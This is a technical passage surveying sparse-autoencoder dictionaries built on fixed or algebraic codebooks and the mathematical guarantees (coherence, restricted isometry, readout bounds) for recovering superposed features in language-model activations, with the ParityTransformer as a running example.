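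An algebraic mask, such as one built with DeVore's polynomial construction, could replace the random one. DeVore's construction would limit how many coordinates any two vectors share, but the theorem requires expansion for much larger groups of vectors.

### What the mask costs in practice

Mendoza-Smith trained dictionaries of 16,384 vectors with k = 64 on two models with 2,048 dimensions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The main score, recovered loss, measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own activation. A score of 1 means it predicts text as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than with the activation set to zero. The results below are for layer 12, with codes from either the trained encoder or matching pursuit.

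| Dictionary | Reduction in learned values | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, pursuit | Llama, encoder | Llama, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, s = 7 | 293× | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, s = 30 | 68× | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Expander, s = 102 | 20× | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Dense, 240 vectors | 68× | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Dense, 816 vectors | 20× | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |
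| Dense, 16,384 vectors | 1× | 0.983 | | 0.958 | |

On Qwen, the sparsest dictionary keeps 84% of the full dense SAE's recovered loss with 293 times fewer learned values. On Llama it keeps 63%.

The 84% figure makes the method look better than it is, because setting a whole layer's activation to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Zeroing the activation raises Qwen's loss from 2.29 nats to 15.98. A score of 0.828 therefore means a loss of about 4.6 nats, so the model gives the correct next token about a tenth of its usual probability, as a geometric average. The dense SAE raises the loss by only about 0.23 nats.

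A smaller dense dictionary is also a strong competitor. A dense SAE with as many learned dictionary values as the expander at s = 30 has only 240 vectors, yet with trained encoders it does slightly better than the expander on Qwen and clearly better on Llama. Matching pursuit nearly removes this difference, so most of it was an amortisation gap at that size. But at s = 102 on Llama, pursuit only narrows the dense lead from 0.115 to 0.082. Pursuit is also slow, processing 13,000 tokens per second in a test with s = 7 on Pythia-70M, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

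But a dictionary of 240 vectors in 2,048 dimensions can't represent superposition, because it has fewer vectors than dimensions. Its good score therefore isn't evidence that it recovered features.

Two further controls on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions, test whether the positions matter. The first, a clustered mask, divides the coordinates into separate blocks of size s and confines each vector to one block, so many vectors share exactly the same positions. For the second, Mendoza-Smith trained a dense SAE, kept the s largest values in each vector, and retrained those values. Recovered loss was as follows, compared with 0.947 for the dense SAE.

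| s | Random mask | Clustered mask | Positions taken from a dense SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.829 |
| 50 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| 200 | 0.902 | 0.829 | 0.934 |

Clustering does serious harm only at s = 200, where there are just two blocks and the share of dead features rises from 0.7% to 6.2%. Mendoza-Smith concludes that diverse positions matter. But clustering destroys expansion at every value of s and makes almost no difference at s = 7 and s = 50, so expansion doesn't seem to be what makes the sparser dictionaries work.

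Taking the positions from a dense SAE helped every time, and at s = 200 it closed about 70% of the gap to the dense SAE. The positions therefore contain information about the network that a random mask lacks, but getting it requires a second training run.

The sparsest dictionaries are also harder to interpret. Two language models rated from 1 to 5 how well the passages that activated a feature fit a single theme. They rated 25 features from each of three Pythia-70M dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary a feature came from. The average rating was 3.59 for the dense SAE, 3.72 for the expander at s = 200 and 2.83 at s = 7. The standard errors are about 0.2, so the first two averages are indistinguishable, but the drop at s = 7 is too large to be noise.

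At s = 7, the features also differ from those in the dense SAEs used for comparison. About 85% of them fired on largely different tokens from any dense SAE feature, compared with 68% between two dense SAEs with different random seeds.

Geometry limits how closely such a dictionary can match the network's directions. If a feature direction is spread evenly over all d coordinates, its cosine with any vector that has s nonzero coordinates is at most √(s/d). This limit is 0.06 for s = 7 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.62 for s = 200 in 512, while the usual threshold for a match in studies of feature recovery is at least 0.7. Partly for this reason, Mendoza-Smith compares features by when they fire. An entry can fire on the right tokens while pointing in a very different direction from the feature, which is enough to detect a concept but not to edit it precisely.

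A fixed mask also makes failures harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists several reasons a search for a feature might fail, including the dictionary's constraints, the training data and the encoder. An expander SAE may miss a feature only because its mask allowed no vector to use the right coordinates.

### Sparse combinations of a base dictionary

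An expander SAE treats the network's coordinate axes as special, since each of its vectors combines a few of them. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, had already proposed a more general design for images. They write the dictionary as

D = ΦA,

where Φ is a fixed base dictionary and each column of A has only a few nonzero entries. Each dictionary vector is then a combination of a few base vectors. If Φ is the identity matrix, the base vectors are the coordinate axes, as in an expander SAE. The important difference is that Rubinstein and colleagues learn the positions of the nonzero entries as well as their values.

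Rubinstein and colleagues learn the dictionary with an adapted version of K-SVD. After finding the best new direction for a dictionary vector, their method replaces that direction with a nearby combination of a few base vectors. They found that the simpler approach of training an ordinary dictionary and approximating its vectors afterwards works poorly.

They tested the method on three-dimensional CT scans, building each dictionary vector from 16 cosine patterns. On a moderately noisy ankle scan, the fixed cosines alone reached 33.07 decibels in about 2 minutes, K-SVD reached 33.48 in about 84 minutes, and the doubly sparse dictionary reached 33.85 in about 5 minutes, including training. The constraint helped because K-SVD was partly fitting the noise. On a head scan at the highest noise level, K-SVD did slightly worse than the cosines it started from.

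This advantage may be smaller for SAEs, since researchers can generate as many activations as their compute allows. Mendoza-Smith trained on only 200,000 activations, very few for a dense dictionary with 33.5 million values, and the dense SAE still performed better. But for large images, *Trainlets* (2016) argues that dictionary learning is intractable without some constraint of this kind.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2017), in *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding*, proved that an efficient algorithm can recover A when Φ is a known set of d perpendicular vectors. It finds the positions first:

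1. Pick two examples, u and v, that happen to share exactly one active feature.
2. Give every other example y the weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩, which tends to be large when y contains the shared feature too.
3. Average the square of each coordinate using these weights. The coordinates that the shared feature uses stand out.

The algorithm then estimates the values at those positions and refines them step by step. Knowing the positions reduces the part of the data requirement that comes from noise by a factor of d/s, from about Nd²/k examples to about Nds/k.

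The theorem assumes that features occur in nearly random combinations, so Levine's objection about co-occurring features applies here too. It also requires that s grow no faster than log d and that N be at most a constant multiple of d. More importantly, it doesn't cover expander SAEs. Even if a network's features did use only a few coordinates each, a random mask would almost never pick the right ones.

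Rubinstein and colleagues recommend a base that already reflects some knowledge of the data. An algebraic codebook could in principle serve as the base, but it doesn't reflect any such knowledge. A Hadamard basis, for example, has the same √(s/d) limit as the coordinate axes for any feature spread evenly over its vectors. Double sparsity therefore relies mostly on learning to fit the data, and the fixed base mainly saves memory and time.

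### Translating activations into a fixed codebook

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, keep the whole codebook fixed. They give each of 2,996 concepts a random codeword with 4,096 entries of +1 or −1, then train a network with 55 to 71 million parameters to turn a language model's activations into combinations of these codewords. The codewords don't have to match the model's own directions, because the trained network translates between them.

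The main experiment uses analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso". Multiplying the codewords for Mexico and peso coordinate by coordinate gives a vector that stands for the pair and is nearly perpendicular to both codewords. Adding the vector for Denmark and krone, and keeping only the signs, gives the code for the whole analogy. Multiplying this code by the codeword for Mexico leaves the codeword for peso plus noise, because every entry of Mexico's codeword squares to 1. The answer is the codeword in the codebook closest to this result.

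The language model reads the analogy without its last word, and the probe must produce the code for the complete analogy from the model's activations. Across six models, the probe's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the correct code, compared with about 0.5 when Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the activations. The probe's top answer was correct 83% of the time, while the language models predicted the right next word at most 48% of the time.

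The models may encode answers that they don't output, or the probe may have learned the answers during training. Its training data included the answers, so it could have learned to pair Mexico with peso and would then only need to detect "Mexico" in the activations. The main tests can't rule this out because they rephrase the analogies but reuse the word pairs from the training data. Shuffling can't rule it out either, because it also removes the information about Mexico. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how well their precautions work. Testing the probe on word pairs that weren't in its training data would be more informative.

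In SAEs trained on the same activations, the right concept was among the ten most active entries 46% of the time, and matching the probe's top answer took about a hundred entries. But the SAEs were trained without the answers or a list of concepts, so this comparison mostly shows the benefit of supervision. An SAE can also find a concept that nobody thought to look for, while the probe is limited to the concepts in its codebook.

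In a second experiment, the code was a sum of codewords for the main words in a question. The cosine for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.53, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. The probe also can't map codes back to activations, so researchers can't edit a code and see how the model responds. Bronzini and colleagues tried a two-way version for steering, but their main results are correlations.

An algebraic codebook could make the decoding step more reliable. Deng and Raviv give an algorithm that provably recovers each codeword from a noisy sum of a limited number of their codewords. It uses rounding to count how often each field element occurs in each block of coordinates, then searches for polynomials that fit the counts. The search works even if some counts are wrong. The probe would have to output the sum itself, because keeping only the signs destroys the counts. But the guarantee covers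 only the decoding of the probe's output. If the probe has learned to supply "peso" on its own, the algorithm will recover "peso" whether or not the language model represented it.

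## How many active features can be recovered with a guarantee

Even if a codebook fits the network, so that every activation is a weighted sum of k codewords, a decoder still has to work out which codewords are active and how strongly. In the ParityTransformer, the bottleneck records the active codewords, but the MLP receives only the sum of 48 vectors. The number of codewords a decoder can separate depends on whether it must succeed for every combination or only for most, and on how much computation it can use.

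### The coherence guarantee

The simplest guarantee needs only the coherence μ. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active codewords, gave the same activation. Their difference u would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary would turn it into the zero vector. Let u_i be the largest entry in absolute value. Projecting the zero vector onto f_i gives

u_i = −Σ_{j≠i} u_j ⟨f_i, f_j⟩.

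The sum has at most 2k − 1 nonzero terms, each no larger than μ|u_i|, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. Two such codes therefore can't exist if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Under the same condition, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the code. If the strongest active codeword has strength a, its projection is at least a − (k − 1)μa, while the projection onto an inactive codeword is at most kμa. The first bound is larger exactly when (2k − 1)μ < 1, so the method's first choice is an active codeword. After the method refits the strengths, the remainder is still a weighted sum of the same k codewords, so the argument applies again. The remainder is also perpendicular to every codeword already chosen, so the method never picks one twice and finishes in k steps.

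| Dictionary | Dimensions | Vectors | Coherence | Active features guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiangular frame from 44 points | 946 | 1,936 | 0.023 | 21 |
| Kerdock, with axes | 1,024 | 525,312 | 0.031 | 16 |
| Kloosterman | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | at most 0.063 | 8 |
| Kloosterman | 2,048 | 4,194,304 | at most 0.045 | 11 |
| DeVore, q = 32, degree at most 3 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.094 | 5 |
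| Odd powers, m = 3 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | at most 0.125 | 4 |
| Random draw | 1,024 | 32,768 | about 0.19 | 3 |

The two Kloosterman rows use the bound that Mack and colleagues prove for their dictionary. Using Lachaud and Wolfmann's exact values instead would raise the guaranteed number of active features from 11 to 12 at 2,048 dimensions and leave the other row at 8.

The ParityTransformer has 48 active features, far more than this guarantee covers. In the smaller model, 16 of them are coordinate axes and 32 are codewords. If all have strength 1, the axes can shift the projection onto an inactive codeword by up to 16/32 = 0.5 and the codewords by up to 32 × 0.0625 = 2, for a total of 2.5. Guaranteeing 48 features requires μ < 1/95. The Kloosterman code first achieves that at 65,536 dimensions, and even a very large dictionary with the lowest possible coherence would need about 9,000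 dimensions.

A better proof could raise some of these numbers, but not by much. In the equiangular frame, the 44 vectors belonging to one point add up to zero. Any 22 of them at strength 1 therefore give the same activation as the other 22 at strength −1, so the exact limit for guaranteed recovery is 21 active features.

The Kloosterman code has a similar collision at 32 active features. The field with 1,024 elements contains a smaller field with 32 elements. Let V be the set of 32 elements a for which Tr(aξ) = 0 for every ξ in the smaller field. The 32 codewords (a, 0) with a in V sum to 32/√1024 = 1 at the coordinates in the smaller field, where every sign is positive, and to 0 everywhere else, where half of the signs are negative. For any nonzero b in V, the 32 codewords (a, b) with a in V have the same sum, because the smaller field contains the inverses of its elements and so Tr(bξ⁻¹)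 is also 0 there. The two sets of 32 codewords have no members in common but produce identical activations, so no decoder can tell them apart.

If any combination of codewords can occur, the true limit for this code at 1,024 dimensions is therefore between 8 and 31. The ParityTransformer uses only part of the code, and its hierarchy rules out many combinations, so this collision may never occur there.

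### The restricted isometry property

Random vectors come last in the table, yet for large d they have the best known guarantees. Coherence ignores the way many small overlaps with different signs cancel, while the restricted isometry property (RIP) takes it into account. A dictionary D has this property for k active features, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every list of strengths a with at most k nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sparse code. The smallest δ that works is δ_k.

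Bandeira and colleagues cite a theorem showing that a decoder can recover any code with k active features if δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Among all codes that reproduce the activation, the decoder chooses the one with the smallest total strength Σ|a_j|. Standard software solves this problem efficiently. If the activation contains noise of length at most ε, the error in the recovered code is at most a constant times ε.

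Low coherence implies the property, but only for small k. Expanding ‖Da‖² gives ‖a‖² plus cross terms a_i a_j⟨f_i, f_j⟩, which add up to at most (k − 1)μ‖a‖². So δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ. For the Kloosterman code, this bound guarantees recovery of only 3 active features at 1,024 dimensions and 5 at 2,048. These counts are lower than before because the theorem also covers noise.

A large dictionary can't have coherence much below 1/√d, so this argument can't guarantee recovery of more than a constant multiple of √d active features. Researchers call this the square-root bottleneck.

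Random dictionaries avoid this limit. For any one set of k random vectors, the chance that the dictionary badly distorts some combination of them shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of possible sets grows roughly like e^(k log(N/k)), so a dimension of order k log(N/k) is enough to avoid bad distortion in all of them at once with high probability. The guarantee therefore holds for k up to a value nearly proportional to d.

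It is hard to verify that a particular random codebook has the restricted isometry property. A dictionary of 33,792 vectors, the size of the smaller ParityTransformer's, has about 10¹⁵⁶ subsets of 48, too many to check one by one. Deciding whether a matrix has the property is NP-hard in general (Mixon, 2014, *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property*). An engineer who draws a random codebook can be confident that it has the property but can't prove it, so mathematicians have looked for explicit constructions that do as well.

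At the width of the ParityTransformer, however, random vectors fail the test too. Some combination of 96 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically has a squared length about (1 + √(96/1024))² = 1.7 times what it would be if the vectors were orthogonal, so δ_96 is at least about 0.7. Even a typical set of vectors fails once k exceeds 18. The advantage of random dictionaries over algebraic ones appears at much larger widths.

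### Past the square root

Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues published the first explicit construction beyond the bottleneck in 2011. They used chirps, whose inner products all have size 0 or 1/√d. According to Mixon, they exploited the phases of these complex numbers. The phase of the inner product between chirps (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) depends on (b₁ − b₂)²/(a₁ − a₂). They kept only chirps whose labels a and b come from carefully chosen sets. Large subsets of the b values have little additive structure, meaning few pairs have the same sum, so the phases spread out and partly cancel.

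Their construction allows k to grow as d^(1/2 + ε), but with ε of only about 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Mixon raised ε to 4.4 × 10⁻²⁴, and by 2022 the record was 8.15 × 10⁻⁸. Even with that exponent, the extra factor d^ε reaches 2 only when d has about 3.7 million digits.

Other results depend on unproved conjectures. *On Compressed Sensing Matrices Breaking the Square-Root Bottleneck* (Satake and Gu, 2020) derives an exponent above ½ from a widely believed conjecture about finite fields. It also lists a result by Arian and Yilmaz that would allow k to approach ½p^(5/7) for a prime p. The dictionary in that result has about p/2 dimensions and only twice as many vectors as dimensions.

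In November 2026, *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) raised the exponent to ⅔ without relying on any conjecture. It gives explicit real dictionaries for which δ_k tends to 0 while k grows as d^(2/3 − o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as d grows. (The m in the title is the dimension d.) OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the theorem in a single attempt, and Kümmerle and Mixon then worked out why the proof succeeds and how far its method can go. A group of AI models that included GPT-6 Astra translated the paper's results into the proof-checking language Lean, which verified all of them except the running time of the construction.

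The construction gives up low coherence. It starts from a prime p that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and from the p⁴ points (x, y, z, r) with coordinates modulo p. Two points are neighbours if their difference satisfies

x² + y² + z² − r² = 0 (mod p).

The graph of neighbours is regular enough to give each point a unit vector in d = (p − 1)(p² + 1) dimensions, with only two possible inner products between different vectors. Neighbours have inner product −μ, where μ is about 1/p, and all other pairs have 1/(p² + 1). Since d is about p³, the coherence μ is about d^(−1/3), far worse than the 1/√d of a good code. But only about one pair in p are neighbours, and the other pairs have inner products of about d^(−2/3).

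All p⁴ vectors together would be a bad dictionary. The graph contains lines of p points that are all neighbours of one another, and the vectors on such a line nearly cancel. At p = 11, the sum of 11 of them has squared length 0.99 instead of 11. The construction therefore keeps only some of the points. It treats (x, y, z) as a single element c of a field with p³ elements and sets

r = N(c) + t,

where N is a fixed cubic function called the norm and t takes L different values. This leaves Lp³ points. Because N is cubic along every line, each line contains at most 3L of the chosen points. By similar reasoning, each conic (a curve such as a circle or hyperbola) contains at most 6L.

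A theorem that Joshua Zahl published in 2022 then limits the number of neighbours. Among up to p² points, many pairs can be neighbours only if lots of the points share a line or lie on a certain pair of conics, and the selection rules out both. Any k chosen points therefore have at most about Lk^(3/2) pairs of neighbours, where a bad set could have k²/2. The main estimate follows:

δ_k ≤ C · (L√k log(2k)/p + k/p²).

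The first term comes from the large overlaps, since a typical vector has about L√k neighbours among the others and each contributes 1/p. The second term comes from up to k small overlaps of about 1/p² each. Both terms stay small until k approaches p², which is about d^(2/3).

### The ⅔ barrier and realistic sizes

The estimate uses only the sizes of the overlaps and ignores their signs. Many researchers believed that such arguments couldn't get past √d, but Kümmerle and Mixon show that the limit is d^(2/3). In any dictionary much larger than d, the squared overlaps average at least about 1/d. If every overlap is about 1/√d, then k of them add up to k/√d, which gives the old √d limit. Concentrating the overlap in a few pairs lowers the sum, but a vector with many large overlaps can then make δ_k too large. The best compromise has overlaps of d^(−1/3) and d^(−2/3), as in Kümmerle and Mixon's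 construction. Using the signs wouldn't raise the limit for this construction, because a vector and k − 1 of its neighbours already force δ_k to be at least μ√(k − 1).

For 33,792 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the inequality implies that no argument that ignores signs can prove δ_2k < 0.414 for k above 16. For the larger ParityTransformer, with 34,816 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 26. A proof that covers 48 active features at these widths must use the signs, a different recovery theorem, or assumptions about which features occur together.

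Kümmerle and Mixon's dictionaries don't help at these widths. The one closest to 1,024 dimensions has p = 11 and d = 1,220.

- The proof sets L to log p and k to p²/(log p)⁶, both rounded down. At p = 11 this gives 2,662 vectors, barely twice the dimension, and k = 0. The formula stays at zero for every eligible prime from 7 to 83 and first exceeds √d when d is around 10⁶⁰.
- That choice of k is only a convenient one for the proof, but the constant C in the main estimate is unspecified, so a sharper choice can't be turned into a number either.
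- The vectors can be judged directly. Their coherence is 0.091, which guarantees 5 active features, and the lower bound μ√(2k − 1) on δ_2k rules out passing the RIP test for k above 10.
- To have any chance of passing that test at k = 48, the family needs p = 31 and 28,860 dimensions.

The Kerdock and Kloosterman codes are better choices for a codebook today. The theorem matters more for theory, because it shows that explicit dictionaries can recover many more than √d active features in the worst case.

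### Guarantees for most combinations

Demanding success for every combination may be too strict, since a network uses only a minute share of the 10¹⁵⁶ possible sets. *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, by Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour, replaces the random dictionary with random features. The dictionary is a fixed code, and the theorem covers all but a small share of the possible sets of active codewords. It has three main conditions:

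1. The rows of the dictionary are perpendicular to each other, and each adds up to zero.
2. Multiplying two codewords coordinate by coordinate, and ignoring the scaling, gives another codeword.
3. The coordinates of each codeword, apart from the one whose entries are all +1, nearly cancel when added up.

Linear codes satisfy the second condition automatically, and the third is equivalent to low coherence. The Kloosterman code needs one change because every codeword has a +1 at coordinate 0, so that row doesn't sum to zero. Flipping the signs of a suitable half of the codewords fixes this, and the only effect on a decoder is that some strengths change sign.

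For a large code, the share of sets for which the dictionary distorts squared length by more than δ is then at most about

2 exp(−δ²/(8kμ²)).

This allows k to grow almost in proportion to 1/μ², which for a good codebook means almost in proportion to d. Even if the lengths of most codes are preserved, two different codes could still give the same activation. The paper proves separately that this is rare as long as μ is below about d^(−1/4), or 0.18 at 1,024 dimensions.

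The constants are again the problem. For the Kloosterman code at 1,024 dimensions, with k = 48 and δ = 0.414, the formula gives a share of 1.8, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. The value falls below 1% only at k = 1, where the guarantee is trivial.

The code's actual behaviour is much better than that. For 48 random codewords of equal strength, the squared length is typically off by about √(2/1024), or 4%. In the paper's comparison, random sets of columns from a similar code in 64 dimensions distort lengths about as much as random Gaussian vectors do. So for features that are active at random, an algebraic code probably works about as well as randomly drawn vectors, even though the theorem is too weak to show it at this width.

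These results concern what a good solver could recover. A neuron in an MLP does something much simpler, which is to project its input onto one direction and apply a nonlinear function. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses this plain readout for random dictionaries. Without noise, all N projections are within ε of the true strengths, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a chance of failure), if

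d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

The dimension therefore grows with k log N. Garg and colleagues had shown that a readout needs roughly k² log N dimensions if it must work for every combination of active features.

If every active feature has strength 1, a threshold at ½ separates active from inactive features as long as ε is at most ½. For the ParityTransformer's dictionary sizes and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula then allows 8 active features at 1,024 dimensions and 16 at 2,048, and it requires about 6,000 dimensions for 48.

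A better proof wouldn't raise the limit much. At 1,024 dimensions, using the more exact normal approximation for the interference only raises it from 8 active features to 9. With 48 active features, the interference on each projection is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.22, so it exceeds ½ in size for about 700 of the 33,744 inactive features. At 2,048 dimensions, it exceeds ½ for about 38.

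The smaller ParityTransformer's MLP therefore can't be reading all of its features cleanly. It doesn't need to, because each neuron can specialise in the few features that matter for its output, and training can place features that would otherwise interfere with each other on codewords with small overlaps. But giving each of the 33,792 features its own neuron with a simple threshold wouldn't work.

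### Features that occur together

Of the average-case results, Vompa's theorem allows any active set fixed before the dictionary is drawn, while the theorem for codes assumes a uniformly random active set. The active features in language meet neither condition. A text about Christmas is likely to mention December, for example, and the same groups of features recur.

A small share of bad sets can still cause a large share of errors. If only one set in 10¹⁰⁰ were bad, there would still be 10⁵⁶ bad sets of 48 features. A network that relied on one of them for a common topic would fail on every text about that topic. The error wouldn't average out over many inputs, as it does with random features, because the same features would interfere in the same way each time.

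The ParityTransformer's hierarchy also makes its sets of active codewords far from random, so the theorem for codes doesn't cover them. Mack and colleagues compute each second-level codeword's label by XORing its parent's label with one of 256 fixed bit patterns. Comparing two children of the same parent cancels the parent's label, so their overlap depends only on their two patterns. A pair of patterns that produces an overlap of 0.0625 under one parent does so under all 1,024 parents.

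But training can also take advantage of features that often occur together. Vompa cites work showing that a network may give features such as "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, so that the interference strengthens both. In unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", however, the familiar pattern misleads the decoder. A fixed codebook limits this effect because the network can choose which codeword each feature gets but can't move codewords closer together. That should make unusual combinations less likely to be misread and familiar ones slightly harder to read, though none of these papers tests this.

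The guarantee also depends on the amount of noise, which differs between the two uses of a codebook. The MLP in a ParityTransformer receives an exact weighted sum of codewords, so there is no noise. When a researcher reads a finished network, the dictionary always leaves some of the activation unexplained, and that part is noise. Suppose the dictionary explains 80% of an activation's squared length with 48 features of equal strength. The unexplained part is then about 3.5 times as long as any one feature's contribution. The RIP theorem bounds the error only by a multiple of that length, so it guarantees nothing about individual features.

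The unexplained part of an activation probably contains features that the dictionary lacks, and these can line up with particular codewords every time they occur. If the unexplained part pointed in a random direction instead, it would be harmless, because it would shift each projection by only about a tenth of a feature's strength.

### Why one pass is not enough

An SAE encoder is also a plain readout, with learned directions in place of the codewords. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even if the dictionary satisfies the RIP and a slower method would recover every code exactly.

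The three features at 120° from the first section show why. Suppose at most two are active, with positive strengths, and the activation is (x, y) with f₁ along the x-axis. If features 1 and 2 are active, the strength of feature 1 is x + y/√3. If features 1 and 3 are active, it is x − y/√3. A ReLU unit applies the same linear formula whenever it is on, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. An iterative method avoids this error because it first determines which pair is active.

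Selecting features one at a time helps when more of them are active. With 48 active features of strength 1 in 1,024 dimensions and a dictionary of 33,792 random vectors, the projections onto the active features range from about 0.5 to 1.5, and the largest projection onto an inactive one is about 0.9. An encoder that keeps the 48 largest projections will therefore include many inactive features. Matching pursuit first selects only the largest projection, which belongs to an active feature by a comfortable margin, 1.5 against 0.9. It then subtracts that feature, which reduces the interference for the next choice. A solver can therefore plausibly handle 48 features at a width where plain readout fails at about 10, although no theorem above guarantees it.

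O'Neill and Klindt tested encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time. When they trained the encoders directly on the correct codes, networks with a hidden layer predicted the codes better than an SAE encoder, and wider hidden layers did better still. On activations from GPT-2, the more elaborate encoders found features about as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE.

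Vompa tried two iterative encoders on larger models, one based on matching pursuit and one called iterative hard thresholding. The second starts with a guess at the strengths, projects the remaining error onto all the dictionary vectors, adjusts every strength accordingly, keeps the k largest, and repeats. All the dictionaries were learned, with k = 32.

| Encoder | Explained variance, image model CLIP | Added loss in nats, Qwen3-4B |
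|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.041 |

Both iterative encoders helped on CLIP, but only matching pursuit helped on the language model. Vompa attributes this to a few strengths in language model activations being far larger than the rest, which matching pursuit removes before they can distort the smaller ones. Each encoder was trained together with its own dictionary, so the table doesn't show whether the gains came from better decoding or better directions. A fixed codebook would isolate the effect of decoding, because only the encoder could differ.

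### Decoders that use the algebra

Matching pursuit has to score every codeword at every step. For all 1,048,576 Kloosterman codewords at 1,024 dimensions, that takes about a billion multiplications per step. The structure of the code makes it about a hundred times cheaper. The projection onto codeword (a, b) is, up to scaling,

Σ_ξ (−1)^Tr(aξ) · [(−1)^Tr(bξ⁻¹) x_ξ].

For a fixed b, one can first flip the signs in the square brackets. The projections for all 1,024 values of a are then a Hadamard transform of the result, which a standard fast algorithm computes with about 10,000 additions. Repeating this for every b takes about 10 million additions. The projections are exact, so this shortcut works with noise, graded strengths and features that occur together.

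Some codes, most clearly chirps, allow decoders that never score the codewords one by one. A chirp decoder multiplies the activation by the complex conjugate of a shifted copy of itself. For a single chirp with exponent ax² + bx, the quadratic terms cancel and leave a pure frequency that depends on a. A Fourier transform shows this frequency as a peak, which gives a, and a second transform gives b. *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices* reports a decoding time proportional to k·d·log d. For the Delsarte–Goethals codes, a family that includes a complex-valued version of the Kerdock code, the decoding time is k² times a little more than log²N.

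Here too, the faster method has a drawback, because interference grows with the number of active features. When k chirps of equal strength are active, each pair of different chirps adds a cross term of relative size 1/√d, and together these terms typically reach k/√d. At d = 1,021, that is about a quarter of a peak's height for 8 active chirps but 1.5 times its height for 48, enough to hide the peaks if only a single shift is used. The method also depends on the quadratic exponent. The Kloosterman code uses ξ⁻¹, which multiplying by a shifted copy doesn't simplify.

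Decoders based on Reed–Solomon codes can be even faster, taking time proportional to k². Some of them encode the active codewords as the roots of a polynomial, and a little noise in the coefficients can move the roots a long way. Deng and Raviv's decoder avoids this by rounding to whole numbers first, so it works only if every codeword's strength is a whole number. A trained network's features have graded strengths, so the decoder can't recover them. An engineer who builds the code into a network could make the bottleneck round its strengths, but nobody has measured how much that would reduce performance.

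## Whether a codebook that ignores the network can match its features

The guarantees in the previous section assume that every activation is a sum of codewords. In a trained network, this requires codewords close to the directions that training happened to produce, and low coherence does very little to ensure that the codebook contains them.

### Packing and covering

Coherence measures how well a codebook packs the sphere of directions, meaning how far apart its vectors are. Matching unknown features requires a covering, in which every direction has a codeword nearby. A good packing can still be a poor covering. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the coordinate axes have a coherence of 0, the best possible, but the direction with equal entries in every coordinate has a cosine of only 1/√2304, or about 0.02, with each axis.

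A full packing does guarantee some covering. If no vector can be added to a codebook without raising its coherence above μ, then every direction has a cosine above μ, in absolute value, with some codeword, because otherwise it could be added. Lowering the coherence improves the packing but weakens this guarantee. For a full codebook with a coherence of 0.06, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.06.

A typical direction does slightly better. The cosine between a given feature direction and a random codeword is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.021. In a codebook with 73,728 vectors, the size of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B, the largest cosine is a little over four standard deviations from zero, or about 0.09. The nearest codeword is therefore about 85° away from the feature.

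Making the codebook larger hardly helps. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, calculate how much of the sphere lies within a given distance of a line. For a cosine of at least c, in absolute value, a single codeword covers a share of roughly

2(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) / (c√(2π(d−1))).

The codewords' shares must add up to at least 1, which sets a minimum size for the codebook. At d = 2304, the minimum is as follows.

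| Cosine guaranteed for every direction | Codewords needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 640,000 |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 0.3 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁴⁵ |
| 0.7 | 10³³⁸ |

The last row uses the usual threshold for a match. Adding coefficients can make the odd-power codes from the second section arbitrarily large, but reaching 10¹⁴⁵ vectors in 2,048 dimensions would take 44 coefficients. The bound on their coherence would then be above 1, which is uninformative because coherence can't exceed 1.

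These figures are for arbitrary directions, and some features are easier to match. A feature represented by a single neuron lies along a coordinate axis, so a codebook that includes the axes would contain it.

### What happens to a feature without a codeword

Suppose only one feature is active, at strength 1, and no codeword is close to it. The nearest codeword accounts for less than 1% of the feature's squared length, so the code has to add many more codewords to represent it.

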